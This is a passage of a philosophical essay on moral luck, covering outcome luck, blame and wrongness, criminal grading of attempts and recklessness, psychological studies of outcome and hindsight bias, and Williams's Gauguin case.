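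That works better for the gunman than for Ursula. She had a 98% chance of getting home without killing anyone, so one would not normally expect her accident. Michael Moore could say that the accident still needed no unusual explanation, since drunk drivers do sometimes run people over. But a defender of the Control Principle can accept this use of the word "luck" and still ask why Ursula should deserve more blame because of where a child was standing.

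Michael Otsuka has a more promising replacement for the principle. He thinks you can be blameworthy only if you had enough control to avoid blame entirely, but that how much blame you deserve can then depend on what happens. A careful driver who kills a dog that runs into the road deserves no blame, because he could not have avoided the accident by driving properly. Ursula could have avoided all blame by taking a taxi. By driving, she accepted the risk of causing a death and deserving more blame for it.

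This gives plausible verdicts about all the drivers, and it explains why luck seems irrelevant when someone is wholly innocent. But it doesn't show that Ursula was gambling on how much blame she would deserve. Lara could have taken a taxi too, and someone who denies outcome luck will say that both women deserved the full blame for their recklessness as soon as they drove off.

### Luck before the choice

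Luck affects much more than outcomes. Nagel pointed out that people don't control their upbringing, their temperament or the situations that test them. A concentration camp officer might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Even a person's decisions depend on luck, such as not having a coughing fit at the crucial moment, an example Nagel takes from Joel Feinberg. Nagel thought that if we subtract everything luck has influenced, there may be nobody left to judge.

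This is a problem for anyone who thinks outcome luck is unfair. Hartman, in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality*, describes five women, each of whom differs from the others only by luck:

1. One drives home drunk from a party, hits a kerb and kills a pedestrian.
2. Another does exactly the same, but nobody is standing there.
3. Another gets into her car just as drunk, but it won't start.
4. Another would have gone to the party and driven home drunk, but her employer called her in to work.
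5. The last would never drive drunk, because a drunk driver killed her father when she was a child. Without that loss, she would have been as willing as the others.

If it is unfair to blame the first woman more than the second because of luck, it seems unfair to blame the second more than the third, and so on down the list. The last woman would then deserve as much blame as the killer, or the killer would deserve none. Hartman argues that fairness of this kind would require people to have created themselves, which is impossible. He concludes that anyone who accepts luck in circumstances and character cannot reject outcome luck as unfair.

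The obvious line to draw, between a choice and its results, is hard to place. In the case of the woman whose car won't start, if her act was deciding to drive, the flat battery changed its result, but if her act was driving, the battery prevented her from acting at all.

Michael Moore draws a stronger conclusion from the same facts. He argues that all luck is alike, so if one kind is irrelevant to blame, every kind is. Since luck in character or circumstances clearly does affect blame, he concludes that luck in outcomes must too. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, accepts the conclusion but thinks the argument restates what it is supposed to prove. Someone who holds that luck can affect blame before a choice but not after it is denying that all luck is alike.

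Hartman offers an argument from analogy, using three assassins. Sneezy would have fired, but a sneezing fit stops her from pulling the trigger. Off-Target fires, but a bird blocks the bullet. Bullseye fires and kills her target. Most philosophers who deny that luck in outcomes affects blame accept that circumstances can affect it, so Hartman expects them to agree that Off-Target is more blameworthy than Sneezy. But luck explains both that difference and the one between Off-Target and Bullseye. All three women also have nearly the same thoughts and intentions, and both the shot and the death depend on somebody's voluntary choice. Hartman takes these similarities as evidence that Bullseye is also more blameworthy than Off-Target.

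According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response is that Sneezy and Off-Target are equally blameworthy. It seems much clearer that someone who collaborated with the Nazis deserves more blame than someone who would have collaborated but moved to Argentina in 1929. But those two people led entirely different lives, so their case is a poor analogy for two assassins who both fired.

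Hartman's two pairs also differ in a way that seems to matter. Off-Target had a last chance to change her mind and fired anyway, whereas Sneezy never faced that final decision. Bullseye and Off-Target both faced it and both fired, and no later decision by either of them sent the bird into the path of Off-Target's bullet. Hartman says that to treat this difference as decisive, his opponents need a reason to think that blame depends only on what people freely do. That is fair, but it is also fair to ask him why the bird should affect how much blame Off-Target deserves. His arguments show that opponents of outcome luck can't rely on fairness alone, but they don't show that outcome luck exists.

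### Being responsible for more

Zimmerman answers Nagel by distinguishing the scope of people's responsibility from its degree. Scope is what they are responsible for, and degree is how much praise or blame they deserve. Ursula is responsible for killing a child and Lara isn't, so the scope of Ursula's responsibility is greater, but Zimmerman thinks they deserve the same amount of blame.

People who are guilty of more things usually deserve more blame, but this is no reason to think that the child's death increases the blame Ursula deserves. A burglar who has robbed two houses is worse than one who has robbed one, but the second burglary involved a second decision, and the collision didn't.

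Zimmerman applies the same distinction to luck that comes before the choice. In one example, George kills Henry after Henry insults him. Georg would have killed Henrik in the same way, but he is deaf and never heard Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg deserves as much blame as George, even though Georg is not responsible for anything.

Zimmerman's view is consistent but very hard to believe. Hartman asks us to imagine Charles, who has never gambled recklessly but would bet his family's savings if he lost his job. He keeps his job. His wife, Jan, learns from an angel what he would have done and blames him for it. Charles would be bewildered. He thinks gambling away the savings would be wrong, and he has no plan to do it, so he isn't committed to anything she could protest against. Hartman admits that blame can be out of place even when someone is blameworthy, but the case still counts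 against Zimmerman.

People can accept what Zimmerman says about Ursula without accepting what he says about Georg if they hold that blame requires an actual choice and that the results of the choice don't add to the blame. Hartman would object that they can't defend this position by appealing to fairness or to the fully general Control Principle. They need some other reason for ignoring outcomes, and David Enoch and Matthew Talbert have each proposed one.

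### The coach and the assassins

Enoch compares moral judgment with judgments of rationality. Suppose a coach has to choose who will take the final shot in a tied basketball game. We can judge whether she chose sensibly, given her players' chances of scoring, without knowing whether the shot went in. Enoch takes this to show that we can assess how well people act in the circumstances they face without letting luck affect the assessment. He adds that we have reason to care about such assessments, because how well someone chose once predicts their future choices better than how that choice turned out.

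The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often predict from past results, rationally or not, and that Mitchell Berman has argued from the function of blame to a different conclusion about outcomes. Williams goes further and denies that rational justification is always independent of results. But there is a simpler objection to the comparison with the coach. Defenders of outcome luck can agree that Ursula and Lara chose equally badly while holding that blame also depends on what the choice did to other people, and a coach who makes a poor substitution hasn't killed anybody. Enoch shows that moral judgments *could* be independent of luck in outcomes, and perhaps that one important kind is, but he doesn't show that blame is entirely of that kind.

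Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, tries to fill this gap. He says that being blameworthy means being a fitting target of resentment and similar attitudes. Those attitudes are fitting when someone has committed a moral affront, roughly a failure to show other people the regard they are due. Neither a bad outcome nor the fact that someone caused it is itself a failure of regard. If a man injures you out of malice, the injury is unwelcome, but his malice gives you the grounds for resentment. This argument doesn't depend on the Control Principle, so it would survive even if Nagel's wider worries about luck undermined that principle.

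Talbert supports this view with cases that other philosophers have used to study causation. In one, a man sees a child drowning and decides not to help, although he thinks he could easily save him. He doesn't know that sharks in the water would have stopped him. Carolina Sartorio says that the man isn't responsible for the child's death and is therefore less blameworthy. Talbert agrees that the man isn't responsible for the death but can't see why the sharks should reduce the blame, since their presence doesn't affect how indifferent the man is.

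Sara Bernstein compares two murders, each by a pair of assassins. In the first, either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. In the second, the victim is so hardy that it takes both bullets to kill him. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each assassin contributes more to the first death, because each bullet supplied all the energy needed. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, each contributes more to the second, because the victim would have survived either bullet alone. Bernstein thinks that an agent's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to her causal contribution. Talbert finds it strange that we must choose a theory of causation before we can say how much blame the assassins deserve.

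It does seem strange, but this case doesn't prove much. A believer in outcome luck could say that helping to kill someone makes you more blameworthy, whatever the size of your contribution, so all four assassins deserve the additional blame. This is harder to say about another of Bernstein's cases, in which an assassin misses, but the shot wakes a cassowary (a large and dangerous bird), which mauls the victim to death. Bernstein reports that people hesitate to hold the assassin fully culpable for a death that came about so oddly. Talbert replies that the assassin deserves just as much blame as if the bullet had hit, and this seems right. If so, at least some differences in how a death came about don't affect blame.

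Whether Talbert can extend this to Ursula depends on what we resent people for. Frick argues that we resent them for the injuries they unjustifiably cause as well as for their attitudes. He imagines the parents of Ute, the child Ursula killed, and the parents of Richard, a child Rita endangered but didn't hurt. Rita showed more disregard for other people than Ursula did. If only disregard mattered, Richard's parents would have more reason to resent Rita than Ute's parents have to resent Ursula. Frick thinks this is quite wrong, because Richard's parents still have their son.

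Talbert could say that Ute's parents feel grief and anger as well as resentment, and that only the resentment bears on blame. But that is hard to maintain when their anger is directed at the drunk driver who killed their daughter. Frick's example is a good reason to think that harm can affect how much resentment is fitting. The harm may therefore make Ursula more blameworthy, or blameworthiness and fitting resentment may be different things.

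### Feeling worse without being worse

Even a blameless person may have reason to feel differently about an act because of its result. Williams describes a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. A bystander might wish the accident hadn't happened, but the driver will wish that he himself had done something else, and he may want to make amends. Williams calls this feeling agent-regret. People will probably try to comfort the driver, but they would think it odd if he felt no more than a bystander did.

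Nagel agreed that a driver who kills someone through no fault of his own has nothing to reproach himself for, however terrible he feels. So it can be appropriate to feel much worse about one outcome than another without deserving more blame for it. People who deny that outcomes affect blame can say the same about Ursula and Lara. Both should feel guilty for driving drunk, and Ursula should also feel horror at having killed a child.

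Susan Wolf thinks there is a nameless virtue of "taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences", including consequences for which one isn't strictly to blame. She compares it with generosity, because it means giving more than justice requires. Suppose Ursula told Ute's parents that she had been no more reckless than thousands of drivers who got home safely, and that she therefore felt no worse than they did. She might be right about her recklessness, but she would be a colder person for saying this.

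Darren Domsky objects that this explanation covers only how Ursula should see herself, whereas other people also judge her more blameworthy than Lara. Michael Moore argues that once we accept that Ursula should blame herself more, we have no good reason to deny that she *is* more to blame. Wolf can answer Michael Moore, since a person may rightly hold herself to a standard that others are not entitled to demand of her. Rosebury gives a possible reason for this, which is that people have an interest in excusing themselves and so should be more suspicious of their own excuses than a fair observer would be. But none of this answers Domsky, because it doesn't explain what other people are doing when they blame Ursula more.

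Frick's distinction between acting wrongly and wronging someone gives a better explanation. He similarly separates guilt about having acted badly, which a person can feel even if nobody was affected, from guilt *towards* somebody they have wronged, which involves recognising that they need to seek forgiveness. Lara and Ursula should feel the first kind equally, but Ursula should feel far more of the second towards Ute and her family, because she wronged them far more seriously than Lara wronged anyone. This also explains other people's reactions, since they can be indignant on the family's behalf.

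Frick thinks that whether Ursula is more *blameworthy* depends on which theory of blame is right. Wolf, Zimmerman and Judith Thomson think that how blameworthy someone is depends only on how badly they behaved as an agent, which makes the two drivers equally blameworthy. P. F. Strawson thought that being blameworthy means being a fitting target of resentment, and T. M. Scanlon thinks it means having damaged one's relationships with other people. On either of these last two views, Ursula is more blameworthy but not thereby a worse agent, so Frick thinks we can call her more blameworthy without giving up the Control Principle.

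A comparison with debt helps explain how outcomes could affect the blame someone deserves. Two equally careless farmers leave their gates open. One farmer's cows stay put, and the other's trample a neighbour's crops. The second farmer owes hundreds of pounds and the first owes nothing, but the larger debt doesn't mean the second farmer was more careless. Frick mentions that the German word *Schuld* means both guilt and debt.

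Hartman has a somewhat similar explanation of why people disagree, but he uses it to support outcome luck. Following John Greco, he distinguishes being a bad person from being blameworthy for something that happened. He thinks Lara and Ursula are equally bad people, judging by how they drove, and that anyone who finds them equally blameworthy has confused the two judgments. Zimmerman would say that Hartman has confused being responsible for more with being more responsible. Hartman and Zimmerman agree on nearly every fact about Ursula: she was no more reckless than Lara, she is responsible for a death, and the child's family has far more reason to resent her. They disagree mainly about whether "more blameworthy" should describe her conduct or everything that people may hold against her because of it.

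The first meaning is the relevant one for judging how badly a risk-taker behaved. On that meaning, the outcome makes no difference, and Rita behaved worst of the three.

### Murder, attempts and endangerment

Criminal law seems to reflect the opposite view. As Nagel observed, an attacker can get the lower penalty for attempted murder simply because his victim happened to be wearing a bulletproof vest. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why such an accident should lighten the punishment of a criminal who may be just as dangerous and wicked as one who succeeds.

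The Model Penal Code is partly consistent with Hart's view. It grades attempts as severely as completed crimes, except for the most serious ones. Murder, for example, is a first-degree felony and attempted murder a second-degree one. But the Code treats recklessness very differently. Recklessly putting someone in danger of death is a misdemeanour, which carries at most a year in prison, while recklessly killing someone is manslaughter, with an ordinary maximum of ten years. So failing to open a safe doesn't reduce a burglar's punishment, but a drunk driver may be punished much less severely if he happens not to kill anyone.

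Legal theorists are also divided. *Criminal Culpability and Moral Luck* describes sharp debates in which one side holds that an attempt and a completed crime are equally blameworthy, and takes a similar view of recklessness.

David Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, suggested a way to defend the unequal penalties without believing in outcome luck. He imagined a penal lottery in which people convicted of an attempt draw lots for a severe or a lenient punishment. Their chance of the severe punishment matches the chance their attempt had of succeeding. Two equally guilty people might get very different sentences, but the court would have treated them equally by exposing them to the same risk. Lewis argued that punishing successful attempts more severely amounts to the same thing, with the victim's fate taking the place of the lots.

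Lewis was writing about attempts, but the idea also fits the three drivers. Suppose every drunk driver were caught and received the Code's maximum sentence, ten years for a death and one year for endangerment. When they set out, Lara and Ursula would each have faced an expected sentence of 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1, or 1.18 years. Rita would have faced 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 1, or 4.6 years. The expected punishment therefore reflects how reckless each driver was, even though Ursula serves ten years and Rita one.

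Lewis left it open whether a penal lottery would be just. There is something disturbing about a judge telling Ursula that she was no guiltier than Lara but lost the lottery. Still, Lewis's proposal shows that people can support unequal sentences for two offenders while believing that they are equally to blame.

People might also have practical reasons for blaming or punishing someone more severely when a risk causes harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the need to balance deterrence against privacy. To punish every drunk driver as severely as one who kills someone, the police would need to find them all by stopping and testing many innocent people, whereas a death comes to light without such a search. Henning Jensen similarly argues that blaming people severely for every careless risk would require more caution than ordinary people can manage.

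Criminal sentences depend on deterrence, proof and the cost of policing as well as blame, so they aren't evidence that outcomes change how much blame people deserve. The same point limits Hart's objection. He shows that a difference in wickedness or danger can't justify the lighter sentence for a failed murder attempt, but some other consideration might.

### Blame and wrongness

Suppose that believers in outcome luck are right, and that Ursula deserves more blame than Lara because she killed a child. This says nothing about whether Lara was permitted to drive. Views about blame and views about wrongness can be combined in any of four ways:

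| | Outcomes don't affect blame | Outcomes affect blame |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence decides what is wrong** | Both acted wrongly and deserve equal blame | Both acted wrongly, but Ursula deserves more blame |
| **The facts decide what is wrong** | Only Ursula acted wrongly, but they deserve equal blame | Only Ursula acted wrongly, and she deserves more blame |

(The bottom row assumes that Lara had nothing better to do than drive home, since objectivists would otherwise compare her drive with the alternatives.)

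The top right combination is probably closest to what most people believe before they study philosophy. In Otsuka's version, a bad outcome adds blame only when the agent was already at fault, so Lara's good luck can spare her further blame only if she has done something blameworthy. Her safe arrival may mean she deserves less blame than Ursula, but it doesn't excuse her.

Rejecting outcome luck would not refute objectivism either. Objectivists say that one careful driver acts wrongly and another doesn't when the only difference is a dog that ran into the road. The Control Principle doesn't rule this out, because most of these philosophers use it as a principle about praise and blame. G. E. Moore and Graham can accept it and say that the unlucky driver acted wrongly but deserves no blame. To use luck against them, a critic would need a separate principle that nobody's act can be *wrong* because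 of factors outside their control, and objectivists have no reason to grant that. Critics need a different argument, and the example of the doctor with three drugs caused objectivists the most trouble.

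## What experiments show about judging after the outcome is known

Michael Moore's case for outcome luck starts from the fact that people resent wrongdoers more when the wrongdoing causes harm. This supports outcome luck if people blame Ursula more than Lara because they recognise that the child's death matters morally, but not if the death merely leads them to think that Ursula drove more dangerously. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations by asking people to judge the same decision with different outcomes.

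### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition can have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. On these figures, operating appears to be the better choice, since a 92% chance of 15 more years gives an average of 13.8 years, against 10 without surgery. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

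Outcome bias is letting a decision's result affect your judgment of how good the decision was, even though you already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. If you lack some of that information, a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision, so Baron and Hershey told the students the probabilities.

Another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated a man who turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave him 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated a man who took the $200 lower if they learned that the gamble would have won (9.3) than if they learned that it would have lost (15.1).

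Baron and Hershey's last experiment can show whether people give undeserved credit for success, unlike most experiments on moral luck, which compare a harmful outcome with a harmless one. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. Each would win $20 if the next card was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the proportions in the other. The students said how willing they would be to let the classmate keep choosing, first knowing nothing about the classmate's choices and then after hearing about two choices and their results. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

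For about half the students, the classmate chose the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible after a loss but not after a win, because a winning red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of red cards. The students still tended to trust the classmate more after a win.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation study with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The gap was about 1.1 times the typical spread of individual ratings. This is much larger than in the original study, but the two are hard to compare because the design changed.

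Baron and Hershey's students seemed to be breaking a rule they accepted. Of the eight students in the first experiment whom they asked, seven said that outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven showed the bias anyway. In the replication, only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they also rated the successful decision higher. But most of the others said that the outcome should count. They may have said this to justify the ratings they had just given, or they may sincerely believe that a decision is worse if the patient dies. If they were sincere, the experiment doesn't show that they were violating their own standards. Showing that those standards are mistaken would require an argument, such as Enoch's comparison with the basketball coach.

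### Wrongness and blame

A decision can be foolish without being immoral, so these results don't show how people judge wrongdoing. The psychologist Fiery Cushman tested moral judgments directly in *Crime and punishment* (2008). In one of the stories, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes she will, and whether she does. Separate groups of 160 people answered one of four questions about eight such stories. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

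| | Wrongness | Permissibility | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent believed** | 62% | 63% | 50% | 38% |
| **What the agent wanted** | 21% | 21% | 13% | 30% |
| **Whether harm occurred** | 3% | 3% | 22% | 20% |

The exact percentages depend on how much the stories differed. Jenny either expects to burn her partner or thinks there is no danger, and a smaller difference in belief would probably have explained less. But everyone judged the same set of stories, so the columns are comparable. The outcome explained about seven times as much of the variation in blame as in wrongness. A recent review, Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, also concludes that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by the agent's mental state.

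Ordinary judgments of wrongness therefore give objectivists little support. The results don't clearly favour the prospective view either, because Cushman varied what Jenny believed, not what her evidence supported. Spelman, who thinks people ought to do what they believe is best, could cite the results just as well.

Another of Cushman's experiments makes it harder to treat the blame ratings as support for outcome luck. In one version, Jenny tries to burn her partner with a piece of hot metal. Her partner lets go in time but then picks up a different piece and gets burned anyway. People blamed a would-be attacker like Jenny less in this kind of case than when nobody got hurt. This is hard to justify with any moral principle, because her partner's separate accident doesn't excuse her.

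Cushman suggests that people judge in two ways. They consider what the agent was thinking, and if there has been a harm, they also look for whoever caused it. They partly let Jenny off when they find that she didn't cause the burn, but when there is no burn, they judge only her intentions. If this is right, people's tendency to look for someone who caused a harm can distort how they judge an agent who didn't cause it.

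### Comparing two parents

In Cushman's experiments, each participant saw different stories with different combinations of belief, desire and outcome, so no participant compared two people who differed only in luck, as philosophers do with Lara and Ursula. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, let participants make that comparison. In their main example, Anna tells her two-year-old son to stand near the bath while she answers the phone. When she returns five minutes later, he has drowned. Beth does exactly the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

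Kneer and Machery first asked 196 people about one mother each. On average, people who read about Anna thought the mother had acted more wrongly, was more blameworthy and deserved more punishment than people who read about Beth did. They then asked another 95 people to read both stories and rate each mother separately.

In a repeat of the comparison, 320 people rated two toymakers, John and Frank. Both men buy paint from a supplier that has had trouble with lead in the past, believe the problem is over, and don't test the paint. John's paint contains lead and three children die, while Frank's is safe. The table shows how many people gave both men the same rating.

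| | Anna and Beth | John and Frank |
|---|---|---|
| **Equally wrong** | 89% | 89% |
| **Equally permissible or impermissible** | 96% | 90% |
| **Equally blameworthy** | 87% | 83% |
| **Deserving equal punishment** | 64% | 55% |

The toymakers resemble Clifford's two shipowners, since John's paint was already dangerous when he used it and Frank's was not. Like Clifford, most participants thought this difference did not affect how blameworthy the men were.

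Few people who consider both cases think that the unlucky agent is more blameworthy, which weakens Nagel's appeal to how people ordinarily judge. Kneer and Machery conclude that philosophers have been trying to solve a puzzle that hardly exists. That goes too far, since popular opinion can't settle whether the unlucky agent *is* more blameworthy.

The participants were all in the United States. Kneer and Machery acknowledge that they and most earlier researchers mainly studied Westerners, and they call for cross-cultural work. They note an important exception, a 2016 study by Barrett and colleagues, which found that small-scale societies differ fundamentally in how much intentions matter to moral judgment. So people elsewhere may not judge Anna and Beth alike.

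### Why people judge one case differently

In real life, people usually learn about Anna without a Beth to compare her with. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people about only one of the two mothers to find out why the outcome affects judgment in such cases. Each participant rated either how wrongly she acted or how much punishment she deserved, then answered questions about what she knew and how dangerous the situation was.

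On average, people who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59%, while those who read about Beth put it at 47%. The first group also considered Anna more negligent, agreeing more strongly that she *should* have believed there was a high probability of an accident. But they didn't think she actually knew or believed more than Beth did.

In a similar study of 254 people who read about one of the toymakers, the outcome had no significant effect on judgments of wrongness or blame once Kneer and Machery controlled for these estimates of probability and negligence, but it still had a direct effect on judgments about punishment. The results for the mothers were less clear, because the outcome may also have directly affected judgments of wrongness.

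Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Nobes and Panagiotaki (2023) asked 300 people about someone who unintentionally kills a suspected intruder. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or a family friend. Judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment depended heavily on how negligent the killer seemed and only slightly on the victim's identity. In *They should have known better*, a pair of studies about a driver, most people gave severe punishments only when both the driver had been negligent and the outcome was bad. This resembles Otsuka's view of blame.

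All these studies rely partly on correlations between people's answers. Someone who is already angry with Anna might exaggerate the danger to justify blaming her. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) reduced this worry in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* by asking about probability and negligence before blame, but participants may still have formed a moral opinion before answering.

### The risk in hindsight

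Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how likely an outcome seemed beforehand once you know it happened. According to Baron and Hershey, Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a situation had turned out and asking them what probability others would have given that outcome without knowing the result. People who had been told the result gave higher figures than people who hadn't. Outcome bias is a different error, because Baron and Hershey found that results affected ratings even when everyone knew the probabilities.

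Revising an estimate of a risk after seeing the result can be reasonable. Suppose you think the chance that a toddler left beside a bath for five minutes will drown is either 10% or 50%, with each equally plausible. Your initial estimate is then 30%. By Bayes' theorem, it should rise to about 43% if you learn that a child left this way drowned, and fall to about 24% if you learn that the child was fine. This gap of about 19 percentage points is larger than the one between the two groups in Kneer and Machery's study.

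If you hear about both children and assume they faced the same risk, your estimate should be about 39% for each. So even a perfectly rational person could judge Anna and Beth differently when reading about only one of them and alike when reading about both. The effect shrinks when people can compare cases. Kneer and Skoczeń take this as evidence of bias, but it isn't enough to show bias.

One of their own examples provides better evidence. Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer, houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She decides against flood protection this year and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a torrential downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Among 169 participants, those who read about the flood thought Ms Russel had weaker reasons to expect a dry season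 than the others did. But if nobody saw the downpour coming, the flood is little evidence of how good her reasons were.

In ten experiments with 2,043 people in total, Kneer and Skoczeń also tested ways of reducing the effect. Having people estimate the probability before they learned the outcome, or imagine a different ending, helped somewhat. Having an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand worked best.

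### What is left of the intuition

These findings support a debunking argument, which tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. The debunker can reply to Michael Moore that people would blame Ursula more even if outcomes were irrelevant, because the child's death makes them think she took a greater risk. The reply doesn't depend on whether this inference is biased or rational, because either way people are blaming Ursula for seeming more negligent, and philosophers have stipulated that she and Lara were equally reckless.

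The argument removes some of the evidence for outcome luck, but it doesn't show that outcomes are irrelevant to blame. Someone who believes in outcome luck can also rely on arguments that don't depend on how people react to a single case, such as Hartman's comparison between the assassin who sneezes and the one whose bullet hits a bird.

A defender of outcome luck can also object that Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", not for his death. Hartman could agree that she and Beth are equally blameworthy for leaving their sons, and add that Anna is also blameworthy for something much worse. But this objection can't explain all the results. Kneer and Machery also asked 121 people, without telling them a story first, about two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, but by chance only one causes a very bad outcome. About three quarters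 agreed that the two were equally blameworthy.

The wording of the question may also affect the results. Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the person was. Cushman pointed this out to them, and they report that unpublished work by other researchers suggests that judgments about "blame" depend more on outcomes. Frick could explain this if people tend to use "blameworthy" for how badly someone behaved and "blame" for the resentment that others may direct at them. The experiments would then be compatible with outcomes affecting that resentment, even if outcomes don't affect how badly someone behaved.

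The punishment ratings offer more support for outcome luck. Even when participants compared both cases, 36% wanted different punishments for the two mothers and 45% for the two toymakers, so these judgments can't come entirely from mistaken estimates of risk. But deterrence or some other consideration besides blame might explain them, as with criminal sentences.

A defender of outcome luck can best reply that all the participants were strangers to the people in the stories, whereas Frick's argument concerns the resentment of Ute's parents. A stranger who rates Ursula and Lara as equally blameworthy may be right about how they drove, but we can't infer from that rating how much resentment the parents can fittingly feel.

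## Whether success can justify a gamble afterwards

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that only success can justify some decisions, so judging those decisions by their outcomes is not a mistake. It does seem to be a mistake in the case of Baron and Hershey's students, who trusted a classmate's judgment more after two lucky draws.

Williams's example is a painter loosely modelled on Paul Gauguin. The painter has a family, cares about them, and knows they will suffer badly if he leaves. He goes to Tahiti anyway, because he thinks living there will let him become a real painter. Nobody can tell beforehand whether he has the talent.

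Unlike Lara, who risked hurting someone by driving drunk, Gauguin is certain to hurt his family, and only the benefit of his gamble is in doubt.

### Why no rule could justify him beforehand

Williams first looks for a moral rule that could have permitted Gauguin to go. A rule that great artists may neglect their families wouldn't have helped Gauguin, because he didn't yet know whether he was one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Williams thinks requiring the conviction to be reasonable is, if anything, worse. He asks what would make such a conviction reasonable, and whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art.

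Utilitarians can say, once the paintings exist, that it is better that Gauguin went. Williams replies that this judgment ranks one course of events above another but doesn't explain how the decision to go could be justified. He concludes that only success will justify it. In *Gauguin's lucky escape*, Lang (2018) points out that this claim is slightly weaker than it sounds, because success as a painter would give Gauguin a *basis* for thinking that he was justified, which he would otherwise lack.

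Williams explains why success matters so much by comparing Gauguin's choice with ordinary ones. Someone who plans sensibly and has bad luck is sorry about the result but stands by the way she decided, because she will face similar choices again and has no better method. Gauguin will not face this choice again. If he succeeds, painting will give his life much of its meaning, and he can't look back and welcome that life while wishing, more deeply, that he had stayed at home. If he turns out to have no gift, he will have hurt his family for the sake of something worthless, and his deepest regret will be about the decision itself. Williams says that success can justify the decision *for him* in this sense.

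John Rawls recommended choosing so that you need never blame yourself, however things turn out. Williams objects that the choice helps to create the person who will later judge it. If Gauguin had stayed in France, he might have come to care most about his children, and Williams sees no neutral standpoint from which to compare that life with the one he chose.

The argument therefore applies to few decisions. A large stake isn't enough, because the outcome has to change what the agent finds significant in his life. Lara's safe arrival doesn't make such a change.

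### Two ways to fail

Williams also thinks it matters how a project fails. He calls a failure extrinsic if something outside the project causes it, and intrinsic if it shows that the project itself was mistaken. His second example is Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, who leaves her husband and son to live with Vronsky.

| | Gauguin | Anna | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success** | He does valuable work | She and Vronsky build the life she hoped for | A basis for thinking the decision justified |
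| **Extrinsic failure** | An injury on the way to Tahiti stops him from ever painting again | Vronsky dies in an accident | Not justified, but not shown to be wrong |
| **Intrinsic failure** | He paints and has no real gift | The relationship collapses under the weight it has to bear | Unjustified |

The injured Gauguin has hurt his family for nothing, but he will never learn whether he was wrong about himself. Williams thinks the failure of his project would prove him wrong only if it were true "not just that it failed, but that he failed". Anna's case shows that intrinsic luck can depend partly on someone else. If Vronsky had killed himself, Williams would count that as a failure of her project, because the relationship depended on what he was like as well as on her.

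The distinction rules out the simplest reading of Williams, that good paintings outweigh a broken family. As Lang observes, if only the paintings counted, it wouldn't matter whether an injury or a lack of talent had prevented them. That reading also doesn't fit Anna, whose happiness would have given the world nothing comparable to a great painting.

Good luck can be extrinsic too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral luck describes a hypothetical case in which an eccentric critic makes Gauguin's mediocre work seem important. It suggests that Gauguin would then be neither justified nor unjustified. If that is right, even Williams's standard wouldn't automatically favour someone whose project survived because of a lucky accident.

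### What Williams does not claim

Williams says that Gauguin's family may still have every reason to reproach him after he succeeds, and that his success gives him no right to make them accept his justification. He compares them to people whom a politician has cheated or injured for the sake of a good result. The victims can properly refuse to approve of what the politician did, even though others may approve.

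Williams also discusses a trustee who invests money belonging to children. The trustee could take high risks with his own savings, but he isn't entitled to do so with theirs, even if they would get all the profits. Williams adds that success would not even begin to remove this objection. This case matters more than Gauguin's for judging people who endanger others. Clifford's shipowner was gambling with the emigrants' lives without their agreement.

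In a postscript published in 1993, Williams tried to correct misunderstandings of his argument. He proposed using "ethics" for any scheme that regulates how people treat one another through informal sanctions and dispositions they have internalized. "Morality" would then mean one system within ethics, which emphasizes obligations and is meant to make the most important kind of value immune to luck. He was criticizing that system, so he wasn't recommending that people stop caring about those they hurt. Ethics in his wider sense includes a concern for the people an action directly affects, especially those to whom the agent owes special care, such as Gauguin's children.

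Nagel suggested that Gauguin's feelings about his success need not be moral feelings at all. Williams answers in the postscript that calling them non-moral achieves nothing by itself. If everyone shuns and despises you, and you despise yourself, it is little comfort to hear that these reactions aren't moral ones. Lang thinks this reply also weakens Williams's own position, because if it makes no difference whether a criticism is moral, it's hard to see what Gauguin gains from a justification that protects him only against moral criticism.

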